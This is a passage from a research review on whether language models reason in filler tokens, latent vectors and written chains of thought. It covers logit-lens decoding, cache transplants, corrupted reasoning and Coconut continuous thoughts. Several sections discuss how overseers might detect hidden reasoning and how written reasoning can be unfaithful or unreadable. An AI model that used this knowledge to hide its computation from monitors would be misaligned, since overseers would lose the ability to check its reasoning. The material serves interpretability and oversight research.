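For tungsten plus carbon, 74 would typically be readable at the label and the first few dots, 6 at a later dot, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. The label is the same for every question, so like the dots, it contains nothing specific to the question. The sum is the least surprising reading, because the model got these questions right and was about to write the sum. Without filler, the sum was also easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were only weakly readable and did not appear at separate positions.

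The same pattern appeared in Kimi K2, with both counts and fifty dots as filler. The main analysis used compressed 4-bit versions of the models. DeepSeek V3 gave similar results at its original precision, except that the second number peaked four positions later. A different readout, the Jacobian lens, picked out the same positions and layers.

### What is missing when the answer is wrong

Even when the model answered incorrectly, it had usually found the two atomic numbers. Brauer and colleagues combined the readings from all the filler positions and ranked the numbers by total score. The table shows the percentage of the time each value ranked in the top two.

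| Values in the top two | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34.0 | 55.4 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Sum | 21.7 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 0.7 |

The atomic numbers appeared more often when the model answered wrongly because the sum was not taking up one of the top two places. The sum's absence is partly expected, since vectors just before a wrong answer should favour the wrong number. The presence of both facts is more informative, because it means the model failed at the addition rather than at recall.

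This fits the idea that a model can run out of layers. The two numbers are easiest to read with the logit lens at layers 50 and 51, which leaves about ten layers to add them. But a value may be available to the model well before the logit lens can detect it, so these figures don't show when the numbers first became available.

Recall itself sometimes failed on another task, which asked for a letter in a capital city's name. The name was among DeepSeek V3's top two words for 58.3% of right answers and 47.9% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57.5% and 41.6%.

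### Reading the dots without knowing the answer

In these tests, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. An overseer checking a model for hidden reasoning would not, so Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that uses only the vectors. It applies the logit lens to the upper half of the layers at every filler position, then subtracts each token's average score across all questions to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question is. It adds up the remaining scores and gives the top 50 tokens to a Claude model, which has to guess what numbers the tested model was working with without seeing the original question.

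In one of these lists, the top token is the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune". The tokens "93", "5" and "Np" appear further down. Boron is element 5, and neptunium, whose symbol is Np, is element 93. The eighth token is "Californ", which may come from the sum of 5 and 93, because californium is element 98.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified both atomic numbers for 82.3% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 90.0% of Kimi K2's. Without Claude, the two atomic numbers were the top two numbers in only 35.2% and 74.1% of cases. To find out how much Claude was guessing, the researchers removed all the words from DeepSeek V3's lists, and Claude's success rate fell to 36.4%. It was 39.2% when they kept the words but replaced the two atomic numbers with random ones. Claude could therefore sometimes infer the numbers from element names, but for most questions it needed both the names and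 the numbers.

The method works for values that correspond to a word or number in the vocabulary, and Brauer and colleagues chose their tasks to have such values. It may miss a plan or an intention, because these don't always correspond to a single token.

### Moving cached states between questions

A number can be read from the model's internal state at a dot even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses such numbers, Brauer and colleagues ran it on a donor question and saved the keys and values in its cache. They then ran it on a target question, replaced only the keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's, and let the model answer.

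In the test with one recalled fact, both questions required adding the same number. For example, the donor question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 62 (97), and the target question for the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (76). If the model relies on what is stored at the dots, the transplant should shift its answer from 76 towards 97.

Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% of the cases where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. The effect grew with the length of the filler.

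In the chains of equations, paired questions used the same arithmetic but had a different value in the middle of the chain. Across 409 pairs, the transplant raised the donor's answer from 236th to 15th place. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but only 6.4% of all answers became the donor's. Most of the changed answers were wrong for both questions. One likely reason is that the answer position still has direct access to the target question, so the transplant gives it conflicting information from the question and the dots.

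The most precise test used sums of two atomic numbers with 50 dots. For example, the donor might be tungsten plus carbon and the target silicon plus carbon, so that only the first number differed. Including the labels, the filler took up 53 positions. Brauer and colleagues counted a position as holding a number if, at one or more layers, that number ranked first in more than 15% of examples. They then transplanted all the filler positions, only those holding the number that differed, or only the others. The table shows how many places the donor's answer rose.

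| Number that differed | All 53 positions | Positions that held it | Other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 65 (12 positions) | 12 (41 positions) |
| Second | 58 | 49 (16 positions) | 12 (37 positions) |

Replacing only 12 positions had 93% of the effect of replacing all 53. The model gave the donor's answer in 4.4% of cases when those 12 were replaced, in 7.4% when all 53 were, and never when only the other 41 were. The positions where the logit lens finds a number are therefore mostly the ones the model uses to get it.

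These results are hard to explain if the dots only absorb attention or change the model's general behaviour. A pure attention sink would have similar contents for both questions, so swapping its contents should make little difference. The filler positions hold information specific to each question, as Brauer and colleagues also point out.

However, the transplants don't prove that this information causes the gain in accuracy. With filler present, the answer position attends less to the question, so it may get from the dots some information it would otherwise have computed itself. The evidence for a benefit is stronger when the transplants are combined with the accuracy tests, in which the same models gained from filler after the question but not from filler before it.

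### Why the order of the dots is not an order in time

The model computes each layer for all the dots in parallel, so the last dot has no more layers beneath it than the first, even though the sequence 74, 6, 80 looks like a short chain of thought when read from left to right.

*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that neighbouring filler positions receive almost the same inputs from the layer below. It compares filler to enlarging a model's layers and a chain of thought to adding layers. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

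The readings from DeepSeek V3 fit this account. The two atomic numbers are easiest to read at almost the same layer but at different positions, as we would expect if the model looks them up in parallel. The sum, which needs both, is easiest to read eight layers higher. The dots seem to help by giving each number its own position.

### The order of steps in a chain of equations

A sum of two facts is a weak test of whether filler adds depth, because the two look-ups can run in parallel. In a chain of equations, each value normally depends on the one before. In the earlier example (bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21, find 2cad − 29), the values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

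Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare how DeepSeek V3 handled such problems in three conditions: answering directly, answering after 25 dots, and answering with a written chain of thought. They averaged the readings over 500 examples for each condition.

When the model answered directly, the values all appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers but were spread over the filler positions. The pattern held for other types and lengths of filler. With a chain of thought, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

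The computation with dots therefore looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than like written reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that filler gives a model width rather than depth. Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared averages visually on one task, which doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms for dots and written reasoning.

The order of the values also follows partly from the architecture. Without a written token in between, a value computed from another value must come from a higher layer, so a model working through the chain could hardly have produced a different order. The presence of the intermediate values is more informative, because the model could have merged the two formulas and skipped the value of cad. The value in cad's place in the chain was among the top five numbers at the filler positions for 95% of correct answers. This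 fell to about 1% when the researchers compared each problem with the readings from a different problem. DeepSeek V3 thus seems to compute the middle value, although it might also merge the formulas on some problems.

The comparison doesn't show whether filler helps a model use its layers better. Running out of layers is a problem for these models. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two look-ups in a row, in which copying a vector from a late layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Dots can't copy a vector back, but they might help a model find the first fact at an earlier layer. If they do, intermediate values should become readable at lower layers with dots than without them, which the order of the values alone can't show.

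On the benchmarks in *The Temporal Residual* (2026), extra positions helped only when they also added depth. The paper describes a pretrained model altered so that each position passes a state to the next, which makes every filler token a further serial step. After training with filler, this model gained ten points from filler tokens, and setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain. Filler lowered the accuracy of a model trained the same way without the carried state.

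### Gains when filler cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers while a mask kept the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. The mask should remove any gain that comes from working on the problem at those positions, but their results point to a different explanation for the gain.

With no examples in the prompt, the model scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% after a count, and 60.7% when a mask kept the count from reading any earlier text. Baherwani and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can reveal changes too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. It rose by 0.63 without the mask and 0.64 with it. The gain also persisted under the mask in a second set of runs that started from a lower accuracy.

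| Filler and prompt | No filler (%) | Filler (%) | Filler that cannot read earlier text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, no examples | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| Random numbers, ten examples | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 |

The researchers then blocked one source of information at a time. For the count, stopping the filler positions from reading one another lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%. Stopping them from reading the question lowered it from 50.4% to 49.5%. With random numbers and ten examples, blocking the question made no difference, but blocking the examples lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 66.1%.

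These smaller differences are hard to interpret because a change of a point or two could be chance. Each score comes from 1,000 problems, and repeated runs of the same unmasked condition with random numbers ranged from 65.7% to 67.6%. We can be more confident that the gain remains when the filler cannot attend to any earlier tokens, since this happened in all three comparisons.

The masked filler can still affect the answer. The answer position can attend to the filler vectors, which add the same kind of signal whatever the question is. The filler tokens also take attention away from other tokens and put more distance between the question and the answer. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the lost attention or the added distance may be responsible. A shared signal or a change in distance might, for example, make the model more likely to give its answer in the right form, but the experiments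 don't identify the cause.

### Good and bad filler, layer by layer

Baherwani and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B count the variables in a short piece of code, a task on which every kind of filler helped. A list of animals helped a lot, but Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Both fillers took up about 100 positions, so the number of positions alone could not explain the difference.

They first used activation patching to look for the layers responsible. They ran the model with animals as filler, then copied its vectors at all the filler positions in one layer into a run with Fibonacci numbers as filler. They measured the effect as recovery, where 1 means the Fibonacci run became as accurate as the animal run and 0 means the copying did not help.

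| Layer copied | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Copying the vectors at any measured layer up to layer 30 recovered more than 90% of the gap. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But a vector at layer 0 contains little except the token itself, so copying it is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals, and would recover most of the gap wherever the useful computation took place. The researchers acknowledge that early vectors may influence later computation without containing its results.

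Recovery falls after layer 30. When researchers patch a high layer, the answer position has already read the Fibonacci vectors at all the lower layers, so the decline suggests that it takes most of the useful information from the filler between about layers 30 and 70. Patching a single position had no meaningful effect at any layer, so the useful signal is spread over the filler.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the average of the vectors at the filler positions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

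| Layer | No filler (%) | Animals (%) | Fibonacci numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 48.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 53.3 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| 45 | 41.3 | 60.7 | 51.3 |
| 60 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 53.3 |
| 75 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 54.7 |
| 90 | 48.0 | 69.3 | 44.7 |

The probes did no better than chance at layer 0, although patching that layer recovered 95% of the gap. This supports the view that patching there works by changing the filler rather than by transferring results. From layer 15 upwards, the animal positions held more information about the answer than the Fibonacci positions. The probes for Fibonacci numbers did about as well as those for prompts without filler.

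These results are compatible with extra computation at the animal positions, but they don't establish it. A probe can find information that the model never uses. The logit lens has the same weakness, so the transplants are especially important evidence for DeepSeek V3. Baherwani and colleagues copied vectors between two fillers, so their patching shows that the choice of filler affects the answer, but not that the filler positions hold anything specific to the question.

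The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty positions of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animals alone. When the halves were reversed, the model did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. The first tokens may affect how the model processes the rest of the filler, since later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

### Shifts in the first layer

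The activation shifts that Shi and colleagues measured could in principle explain gains from filler that carries no information about the question. They produced these shifts in the first layer either by putting rows of slashes before the question or by changing the activations directly, and both methods raised scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.4% of the MATH-500 problems normally, 75.0% with slashes and 73.4% with the direct change. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 43.0%, 44.9% and 45.8%.

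Shi and colleagues suggest that the shift helps because digits, operators and conjunctions normally leave more of the first layer nearly inactive than other words do. They found a clear effect on attention only in the first layer. In the second and third layers, attention to the original words did not change in a regular way.

The effect of the slashes depended heavily on their position. They helped when placed between the general instructions and the question. They lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 69.6% when placed at the start of the instructions, and to 51.2% at a random place in the prompt. At the end, they lowered it to zero because the model just repeated the slashes, so that score doesn't show whether the model could have used those positions to compute.

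This account fits repeated tokens best. Fifty-five copies of the word "he" also helped, because identical tokens contribute nearly identical vectors, which add up to a small shift in one direction. A random sentence pushed the vectors in many directions and did not help. Counts and lists of animals, which helped Qwen3-235B, are also varied, so the account does not easily extend to them. Nor can it explain a shift in the question's own vectors when the filler comes after the question, because those vectors cannot depend on later tokens. The filler could then affect only the positions after it.

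### Which explanation fits which task

The evidence favours different explanations for different combinations of model and task.

| Task | Models | Main evidence | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of recalled facts | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 | Numbers are readable at separate positions; in DeepSeek V3, moving them shifts the answer | Extra width |
| Chains of equations | DeepSeek V3 | Values keep their layer order but spread over the dots | Extra width, perhaps with better use of existing layers |
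| Counting variables | Qwen3-235B | The best filler holds more information about the answer | Undecided |
| Four-digit multiplication | Qwen3-235B | The gain survives when filler cannot read the question | A change in how the model processes the prompt |
| Mathematics with filler before the question | Smaller Qwen and Llama models | A direct shift in the first layer has a similar effect | A change in how the model processes the prompt |

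The results for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B do not contradict each other, because they come from different tests on different tasks. Applying the same mask to DeepSeek V3's sums would directly check whether the model gains by looking up and storing facts at the dots. If it does, the gain should vanish when the dots cannot attend to the question. For Qwen3-235B, if the gain comes from a signal that is the same for every problem, transplanting filler states between two multiplication problems should have little effect.

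## Experiments that edit, corrupt or replace the reasoning text

A chain of thought gives a model extra positions, as a row of dots does. To find out what the words add, researchers change them and see whether the answer changes. They have cut the reasoning short, inserted errors into it, reworded it, and trained models on reasoning copied from unrelated problems.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording in 2023

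Lanham and colleagues found no gain when they replaced written reasoning with dots. They ran three other tests on the same 175-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning averaged only four sentences.

In the first test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the tested model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

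The table shows how often the answer differed from the one the model gave after its full, unaltered reasoning. The percentages are averages over all the points at which the researchers cut the text or inserted an error.

| Task | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by an error (%) | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 1.0 |
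| MMLU (exam questions) | 12 | 21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12 | 23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11 | 20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 | 15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 5 | 11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 2 | 7 | 0.8 |

Removing the reasoning entirely changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra but fewer than 10% on the three science sets. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

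An unchanged answer after an error is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the error or corrected it in the text that followed.

In the third test, another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the tested model continued from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. The benefit of reasoning therefore came from its ordinary meaning, and probably not from information hidden in the choice of words.

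On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers as the models got larger or the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model can often predict the answer without the reasoning. The trend does not extend to the smallest models, which gained little or nothing from reasoning on the eight tasks.

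### Answers that a model has before it writes them

Newer reasoning models write far more text before they answer, and on easy questions much of it comes after the answer is settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They tried three ways to predict each model's final answer from unfinished reasoning. They interrupted the model and made it choose an option, trained a probe to read the model's vectors at all the positions so far, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the unfinished text had reached an answer.

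On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning. Zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

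One of the easy questions was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

On another question, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer. Such turning points were more common when the model was unsure. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in other traces.

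On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write that it was reconsidering after the probe's prediction had shifted, while GPT-OSS tended to write it before the shift. Both patterns depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they searched for a match. These results do not show whether the written reconsideration caused the change of answer.

The probe also shows that a good deal of the text came after the model had effectively found its answer. If DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. Even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

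These results come from multiple-choice questions with four options, where a model can often recognise the right answer without working it out. They also depend on the model's ability. In smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the probe predicted the final answer to MMLU-Redux questions less accurately at the start. This fits the size trend in the 2023 tests. As models improve, more questions may become easy enough that the written reasoning makes little difference to the answer.

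### Sentences that change the outcome

Interrupting a model's reasoning may not reveal how important a sentence is. If a plan in sentence 13 leads to the right answer only after 20 more sentences of calculation, a model forced to answer at sentence 14 will still get it wrong. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model replaced it with a new one. They discarded replacements with nearly the same meaning as the original, then compared the final answers.

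This design isolates the effect of the words. Both sets of continuations begin with the same question and earlier sentences, so their key-value caches are identical up to that point, and both then add positions. They differ only in the next sentence the model writes and what it leads to, so any difference in their final answers must come from there.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 attempted ten difficult mathematics problems, and the researchers analysed one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The average attempt contained 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step changed the final answer most. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but they had less effect, probably because an earlier plan had already made them likely.

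One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. This sharply raised its chance of reaching the right answer, although there was no such improvement when it was forced to answer at that point. It later noticed that its two results disagreed, checked both calculations and found that it had counted a leading zero.

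The researchers also blocked later positions from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The links they found between sentences correlated only weakly with those from the first method, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. The continuations are better evidence because blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

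Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The outcome of such problems is still open when the model starts writing, so a single sentence is more likely to matter. Their results therefore do not conflict with the early answers to easy exam questions, but they do not show how often reasoning matters for the questions people ordinarily ask.

### Changing a written number

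Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, made more precise changes. They finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to write out long multiplication in a fixed format. They then changed one number in the model's working, deleted everything after that number, and let it continue.

In one example, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. It multiplied 3 by 7 to get 21, wrote the digit 1 and carried 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, which gives the digit 5. When the researchers changed the carried 2 to a 4, the step became 67 and the digit became 7. The model then wrote 59,471 as the product instead of 59,451.

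Across 9,999 such edits to multiplications of two four-digit numbers, the final result matched what the edited number implied in 7,383 cases (74%). The match rate was higher on a second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. These models used the values in their written reasoning, even when the values were wrong.

About half of the 2,616 failures came from shortcuts. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model then copied 7,967 as the result instead of using the digits it had written. Multiplying a number by 1 leaves it the same, so the model didn't need the written steps for this part.

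Zhu and colleagues also removed all the words, such as "digit" and "carry", from the training solutions and left only numbers and symbols. This made the solutions very hard for people to read, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

In a further test, they replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single special vector. This worked nearly as well on multiplication, but it lowered accuracy by 9 points on one size of grid. They also merged neighbouring results, so that the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions, instead of one, between written values. It could still produce small numbers but almost never large ones. A model can do only a limited amount of computation between one written result and the next, as we would expect from its fixed number of layers.

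This setup favoured finding that the text matters, because the model was small, it could not do the larger multiplications without written steps, and its training data always used the same procedure. In ordinary reasoning, it is much harder to say which words hold an intermediate result, or what the rest of the text should look like after one of them changes.

### False results presented as earlier thoughts

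Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested whether wrong numbers in reasoning text could mislead models on problems they could solve without that text. They took correct reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, changed digits in the results at the ends of its calculations, and pasted the altered text into a new prompt as the tested model's "previous thought".

The product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991 is 159,973,388,714,262. After the researchers changed one 8 in the product to a 9, DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication. It reached the correct final addition but wrote the altered number as its result.

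To score a model, they compared the number of digits they had changed, D, with the number of changed digits that the model adopted, C:

r = D / (2D − C)

A score of 1 means the model adopted every changed digit, and 0.5 means it adopted none. On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00. It still scored 0.83 when the researchers told it in the prompt that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored. Its score fell to 0.50 only when they also began its reply with a statement that it would start again. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 with the plain prompt, and o3-mini scored 0.50.

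The experiment used only six word problems, so small differences between models mean little. The altered text was also in the user's prompt, not in the model's own reasoning, so the experiment partly measures how much models rely on what a user provides. Still, DeepSeek-R1 used the altered number even though its context also contained a correct calculation, which shows that a written result can affect the answer even when the surrounding steps contradict it.

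### Reasoning from the wrong maze

The strongest evidence that the meaning of reasoning text is unimportant comes from models trained on the wrong reasoning from the start. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained the maze, a record of a search and a correct path.

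The records came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is what the distance to the goal would be if there were no walls. The record lists every cell the algorithm considered, with both numbers, so a program can check whether each step is valid. This is not possible with reasoning in ordinary language.

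For one group of models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze was paired with the search from a different maze, while the final path was still correct for the maze in the question. The table shows how often the models found a valid path in new mazes of the type they had trained on.

| Training | Mazes without loops (%) | Grids with random walls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | – |
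| Correct searches | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| Searches of other mazes | 83.3 | 89.1 |
| Correct searches, then reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Searches of other mazes, then reinforcement learning | 99.5 | 98.5 |

The models trained on shuffled records never produced a valid search for the maze in the question, but they found more paths than the models trained on correct records. Reinforcement learning improved both groups without making their searches more accurate. For the model trained on correct records, the share of correct paths with a fully valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4% on the grids with random walls.

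A single wrong step makes a record of thousands of tokens invalid, so an invalid record could still contain useful information. This does not explain the results for the shuffled records, whose content had nothing to do with the maze.

The shuffled search seems to have worked much like long filler. In the first stage of training, the search was unrelated to the maze, so training didn't push the model to make it informative. The model could still use the thousands of added positions to work on the path. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards whole outputs that lead to a correct path, so it could have taught the model to encode something useful in a search that looks meaningless.

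The jump from 10% to 83% could have explanations other than the extra positions. The search records gave the model far more text to learn from than the paths alone, and it could have learned about coordinates, walls and neighbouring cells from that text. The model also writes the path one move at a time, with the earlier moves in its context, so it could work out some of the route while writing the answer, whatever text came before it. To separate these effects, researchers could give the trained model the same search record for every maze, or no record.

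Longer reasoning text alone did not help. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on 100 open grids with no maze to solve, it found a path in only five. In many cases, it reached the 32,000-token limit without giving an answer.

Another experiment helps to reconcile these results with those of the multiplication edits. Using a smaller training set, the researchers shuffled only some of the records. Accuracy fell when a small share of the records was wrong, but rose again as that share grew, until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct records. A model trained on mostly correct records can learn to rely on them, so an occasional wrong one lowers its accuracy, while a model trained only on irrelevant records can learn to ignore their content. Whether the words matter therefore depends partly on whether they were useful in training.

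It is unclear how far this extends to large language models. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after finetuning Qwen3 8B, which was already pretrained on ordinary text. But they finetuned it on one narrow task, and a model trained to ignore irrelevant records of maze searches may still depend on its reasoning text when solving other problems.

### Continuous thoughts

If a model can reason with calculations that are hard to read, it may not need words at all. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method in which the model passes vectors to itself instead of words. It works as follows:

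1. The model reads the question and a marker that starts the wordless phase.
2. At the last position, the top layer produces a vector. Normally the model would use this vector to choose a token.
3. Coconut skips that choice and uses the vector itself as the input to the bottom layer at the next position. This vector is called a continuous thought.
4. The new position passes through all the layers and produces another vector, which becomes the next input.
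5. After a fixed number of thoughts, an end marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the vector as entering the model just as a word would, except that no word was chosen. Each thought passes through all the layers again, so the loop adds serial depth, as a written token does. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, six thoughts lengthen the longest possible chain from 12 steps to 84. A thought can also carry much more information than a written token, which carries about 17 bits.

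Nobody knows what the right vectors would be, so researchers cannot train a model to copy them. Hao and colleagues began with a model trained on written solutions. At each stage of further training, they replaced another written step with one or more vectors and trained the model to predict the remaining steps and the answer. This favors vectors that hold information useful for those predictions, which need not be the content of the step they replaced.

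The table shows the accuracy Hao and colleagues obtained with GPT-2 Small. In the two logic tasks, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the model had to work out which category something belongs to from statements such as "every cat is a mammal". ProsQA has more misleading paths, so it should need more searching.

| Method | School arithmetic (%) | PrOntoQA (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
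| Chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

Continuous thoughts recovered about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning on arithmetic, using an average of 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. On ProsQA, they did far better than written reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that earlier methods of this kind improved logical reasoning but fell behind written reasoning in mathematics.

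Hao and colleagues suggested that a single Coconut thought could represent several paths at once, so the model could search them in parallel. Later tests cast doubt on this explanation of the ProsQA result. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained their own versions of the models and got similar scores. They then stopped the wordless phase after zero to five of its six thoughts. On both logic tasks, Coconut usually gave the same final answer with no thoughts as with all six.

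Coconut's advantage on ProsQA seems to come mostly from its training, since its answers hardly depended on the thoughts. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with pause tokens, where models trained with pauses did slightly better without them. *The Weight of Silence* makes a related argument about chess, crediting the model's trained weights more than the thoughts.

On arithmetic, however, Coconut and CODI, a similar method that passes each vector through a small extra network, generally needed half to two thirds of their thoughts to reach their final answer. On a question about how much water someone gets from 5 pails in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, at 5 litres each, the model answered 85 with no thoughts or one, 55 (the correct answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four or more.

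Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in Coconut's thoughts. For example, a problem about three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each has the intermediate results 30 and 40, and the answer 70. All three numbers were among the top readings, in a sensible order.

When the researchers also allowed numbers given in the question, they could find a complete worked solution this way for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's, compared with 36% and 24% of their wrong answers. The method rarely found solutions by accident. Even when the researchers tried five solutions from other problems, they found one in only 7% of cases for Coconut and 2% for CODI.

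On these simple problems, the thoughts often contain much the same steps a person would write. The method was less successful with longer solutions. For Coconut, it found 99% of two-step solutions but only 38% of five-step ones. Some of the missing solutions may have been present in a form that the logit lens cannot detect, such as a number that takes several tokens. GPT-2 Small is also very small by current standards, and a larger model solving harder problems might use its thoughts differently.

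### Abstract tokens

Abstract tokens are a compromise between words and continuous thoughts. In *Thinking Without Words*, three IBM researchers add 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with names such as "TOKEN_A" but no meaning at first. After reading the question, the model must choose from these tokens only. Each token it chooses becomes the input at the next position, so it passes through all the layers again and can influence the next choice. The model continues until it produces an end marker or reaches 128 tokens, then writes its answer in ordinary language.

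The loop is the same as in a chain of thought, but the vocabulary is much smaller. Each token is one of 64 and can carry up to 6 bits, so a full sequence of 128 tokens can carry at most 768 bits. In practice it carries less, because the trained model uses some tokens much more often than others.

The tokens become useful through training, which begins with three rounds of two parts each. In the first part, the model receives the question, a written solution, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract positions can attend to the written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the abstract positions, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the abstract positions. In the second part, the researchers remove the written solution, and the model learns to produce abstract tokens from the question alone. After the three rounds, reinforcement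 learning rewards sequences that lead to good answers.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the answer.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | Average tokens on MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 | 44.9 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | – |
| Written reasoning, with finetuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 51.5 |
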